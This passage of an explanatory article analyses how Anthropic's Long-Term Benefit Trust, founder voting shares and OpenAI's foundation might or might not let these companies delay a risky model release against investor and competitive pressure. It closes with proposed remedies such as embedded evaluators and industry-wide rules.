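| A state attorney general | Could act on harm or deception, and at OpenAI also on the foundation's duties | Could in theory act on the foundation's duties at OpenAI, but has little basis at Anthropic |
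| OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust | Could replace directors it appoints | Could replace directors it appoints |

Shareholders who sued over an early release would be asking a court to make their own shares less valuable, though a few might do it on principle. Everyone else would mostly have to wait until they were injured to sue, which is too late if delaying the release was meant to prevent a catastrophe. The free tier has even less legal protection, because a person who loses free access has usually suffered no injury that a court recognizes.

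### Anthropic's Trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it didn't think the PBC form was enough. The Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains, it exists to serve a purpose rather than particular people. It owns one Class T share, which carries no right to profits but gives it a say over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, states that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of directors.

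The word "generally" matters here. Ortutay reports that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stock exchange rules normally require such committees to consist of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder has most of the votes.

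Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three shareholder directors, through a single Class F share held by a separate company of theirs. That percentage stays the same if Anthropic issues more stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

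So if the Trust and the founders disagreed about a release, each could have three directors on its side, and the seventh would decide. The Trust couldn't replace that director alone, and the founders couldn't install their own candidate. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), says that before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tied vote. If that rule still applies, the founders could gain by keeping the seventh seat empty, which they could do by withholding consent to any nominee.

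Anthropic's Class E shares also let staff other than the founders vote on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes these as tie-breaking votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That might help the mission, since some of Anthropic's staff are more worried about AI than its customers or investors are. But most employees presumably own stock too, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023.

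Investors may have their own way to remove the Trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The certificate of incorporation has no such provision, so loops infers that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. It is unclear how this "kill switch" works now that the founders hold 50.1% of general votes. Outside investors can't use it without the founders if the founders' votes count toward the supermajority, but if they don't, large investors may have more power over the Trust than the prospectus's cover suggests.

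The original agreement also let Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing shareholders enforce the Trust's terms. The public has no comparable right, so only Anthropic and those shareholders could take the trustees to court for neglecting their purpose.

### How the Trust has used its powers

The Trust has used its power to elect directors. By October 2026 the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. It had left its fourth seat vacant, so its choices held three of the six filled seats. A trust determined to control the company would presumably have filled that seat, although finding a suitable director can take time.

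The Trust's powers may extend beyond electing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. There is no well-known case of the Trust blocking a decision or removing a director. That is only weak evidence that it has no influence, because trustees who get advance notice of a decision can object in private, and managers may drop a plan they expect the Trust to oppose. Outsiders can't tell whether the Trust has this kind of influence or none.

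The founders helped to choose the first trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, an arrangement that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty in October. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. These trustees would probably recognize a badly run company, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a model was ready for release.

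### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it must balance their interests with its mission. It does not tell them that the mission comes first, so its warning is weaker than the one OpenAI's 2019 company gave investors. Anthropic is blunter about control, warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. These warnings give the directors some protection, because someone who buys the shares and later objects to an expensive delay will find it hard to claim that they weren't warned.

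Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic also tells investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Nolan, the company acknowledges that people within it share the concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages aren't promises to act. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company.

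The prospectus doesn't seem to give the board a clear role in releases. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything explicitly requiring deference to the board on such decisions. Both can be right, since a manager may have the authority to pause a release without having to ask the board before going ahead with one.

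OpenAI appears not to have published a prospectus yet. It was still preparing its share sale in early December 2026, and outsiders relied on leaks and press reports for information about its finances.

### Whether money outweighs the structures

OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit foundation's control, which is the best evidence that legal structures matter. The attorneys general would have had much less power to stop the plan if OpenAI had not been a nonprofit. The foundation now has a safety committee with the authority to halt a release, though nobody yet knows whether the committee would use it. Anthropic's structure makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible and prevents impatient shareholders from firing its managers. If Anthropic's founders want to give up revenue for safety, as they did when they refused the Pentagon's terms, investors can't outvote them.

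However, suppliers, lenders and investors can put pressure on a developer even without votes. Anthropic, which has large compute commitments, warns that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and force it to repay debts early. Suppliers can sue over a missed payment, a remedy that the people the mission is meant to protect don't have when a developer misses a safety test. A developer that needs new capital also has to satisfy investors who have no votes, because they can refuse to invest.

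The founders also have a financial stake, with each owning about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal interest in the share price, but they still have a reason to want a higher price because it would give them more to donate. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit, so a delay that lowers the share price would reduce its charitable spending.

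Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that guardians of a mission can defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave the ice cream maker independent directors who could overrule it on social questions. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. After boycotts and a fall in its share price, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job.

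Fried considers Anthropic's Trust a better design because investors can abolish it, so the trustees will push for moderate changes and back down from extreme ones. He and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, too few to show that these guardians usually fail. His argument also depends on the mission rarely needing an extreme decision. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic risk suggest that it might sometimes need one, and a trustee who always gives way before investors get angry couldn't make it.

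These structures are probably most useful when a company's leaders want to forgo money and outside shareholders object. They are much weaker when the pressure comes from the leaders themselves, their staff or a rival. Fried also told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

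### Proposed remedies

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's "mission needs machinery". Better information would be a start, and he expects the questions investors ask public companies to help. Anthropic has gone further by accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

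An outside evaluator can't stop a release, but it can alert trustees or an attorney general to dangers they wouldn't otherwise know about. An evaluator hired by the company has a reason to go easy on it if they want another contract. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluators and charging developers for the work.

Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus that would tell the public about the risks the public bears. This prospectus would achieve more if the law penalized false statements in it, as the law does for investors' prospectuses. Sharma wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Investors are in a good position to ask about this, but many of them would profit if that authority did not survive.

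A legislature could change company law to let an attorney general defend the mission in court by representing the public in cases against very large PBCs, as Delaware's attorney general already does with nonprofits. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement without any change in the law. Giving officials more power is risky, however, because a hostile official could use a vague duty to "benefit humanity" against a company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government may want fewer restrictions on a model.

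These remedies all leave the pressure from competitors in place, but binding rules for every developer would reduce it. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost Anthropic $0.57 billion in forgone sales and another $1.4 billion if some customers left for rivals. If the rivals had to wait too, Anthropic would avoid most of the $1.4 billion loss. The total cost would fall from nearly $2 billion to roughly $0.6 billion, which would make it much easier for a board to choose the delay.

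Such rules are hard to write and harder to apply everywhere. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that competition from open Chinese models, which have fewer restrictions, could tempt American companies to reconsider their guardrails. A rule that covered only American developers might strengthen that temptation. Rules on testing also wouldn't determine what people who can't pay should get. To guarantee them good access, a government would have to require it or help fund it, perhaps with a surcharge like the one Zoë Hitzig proposed when she left OpenAI.
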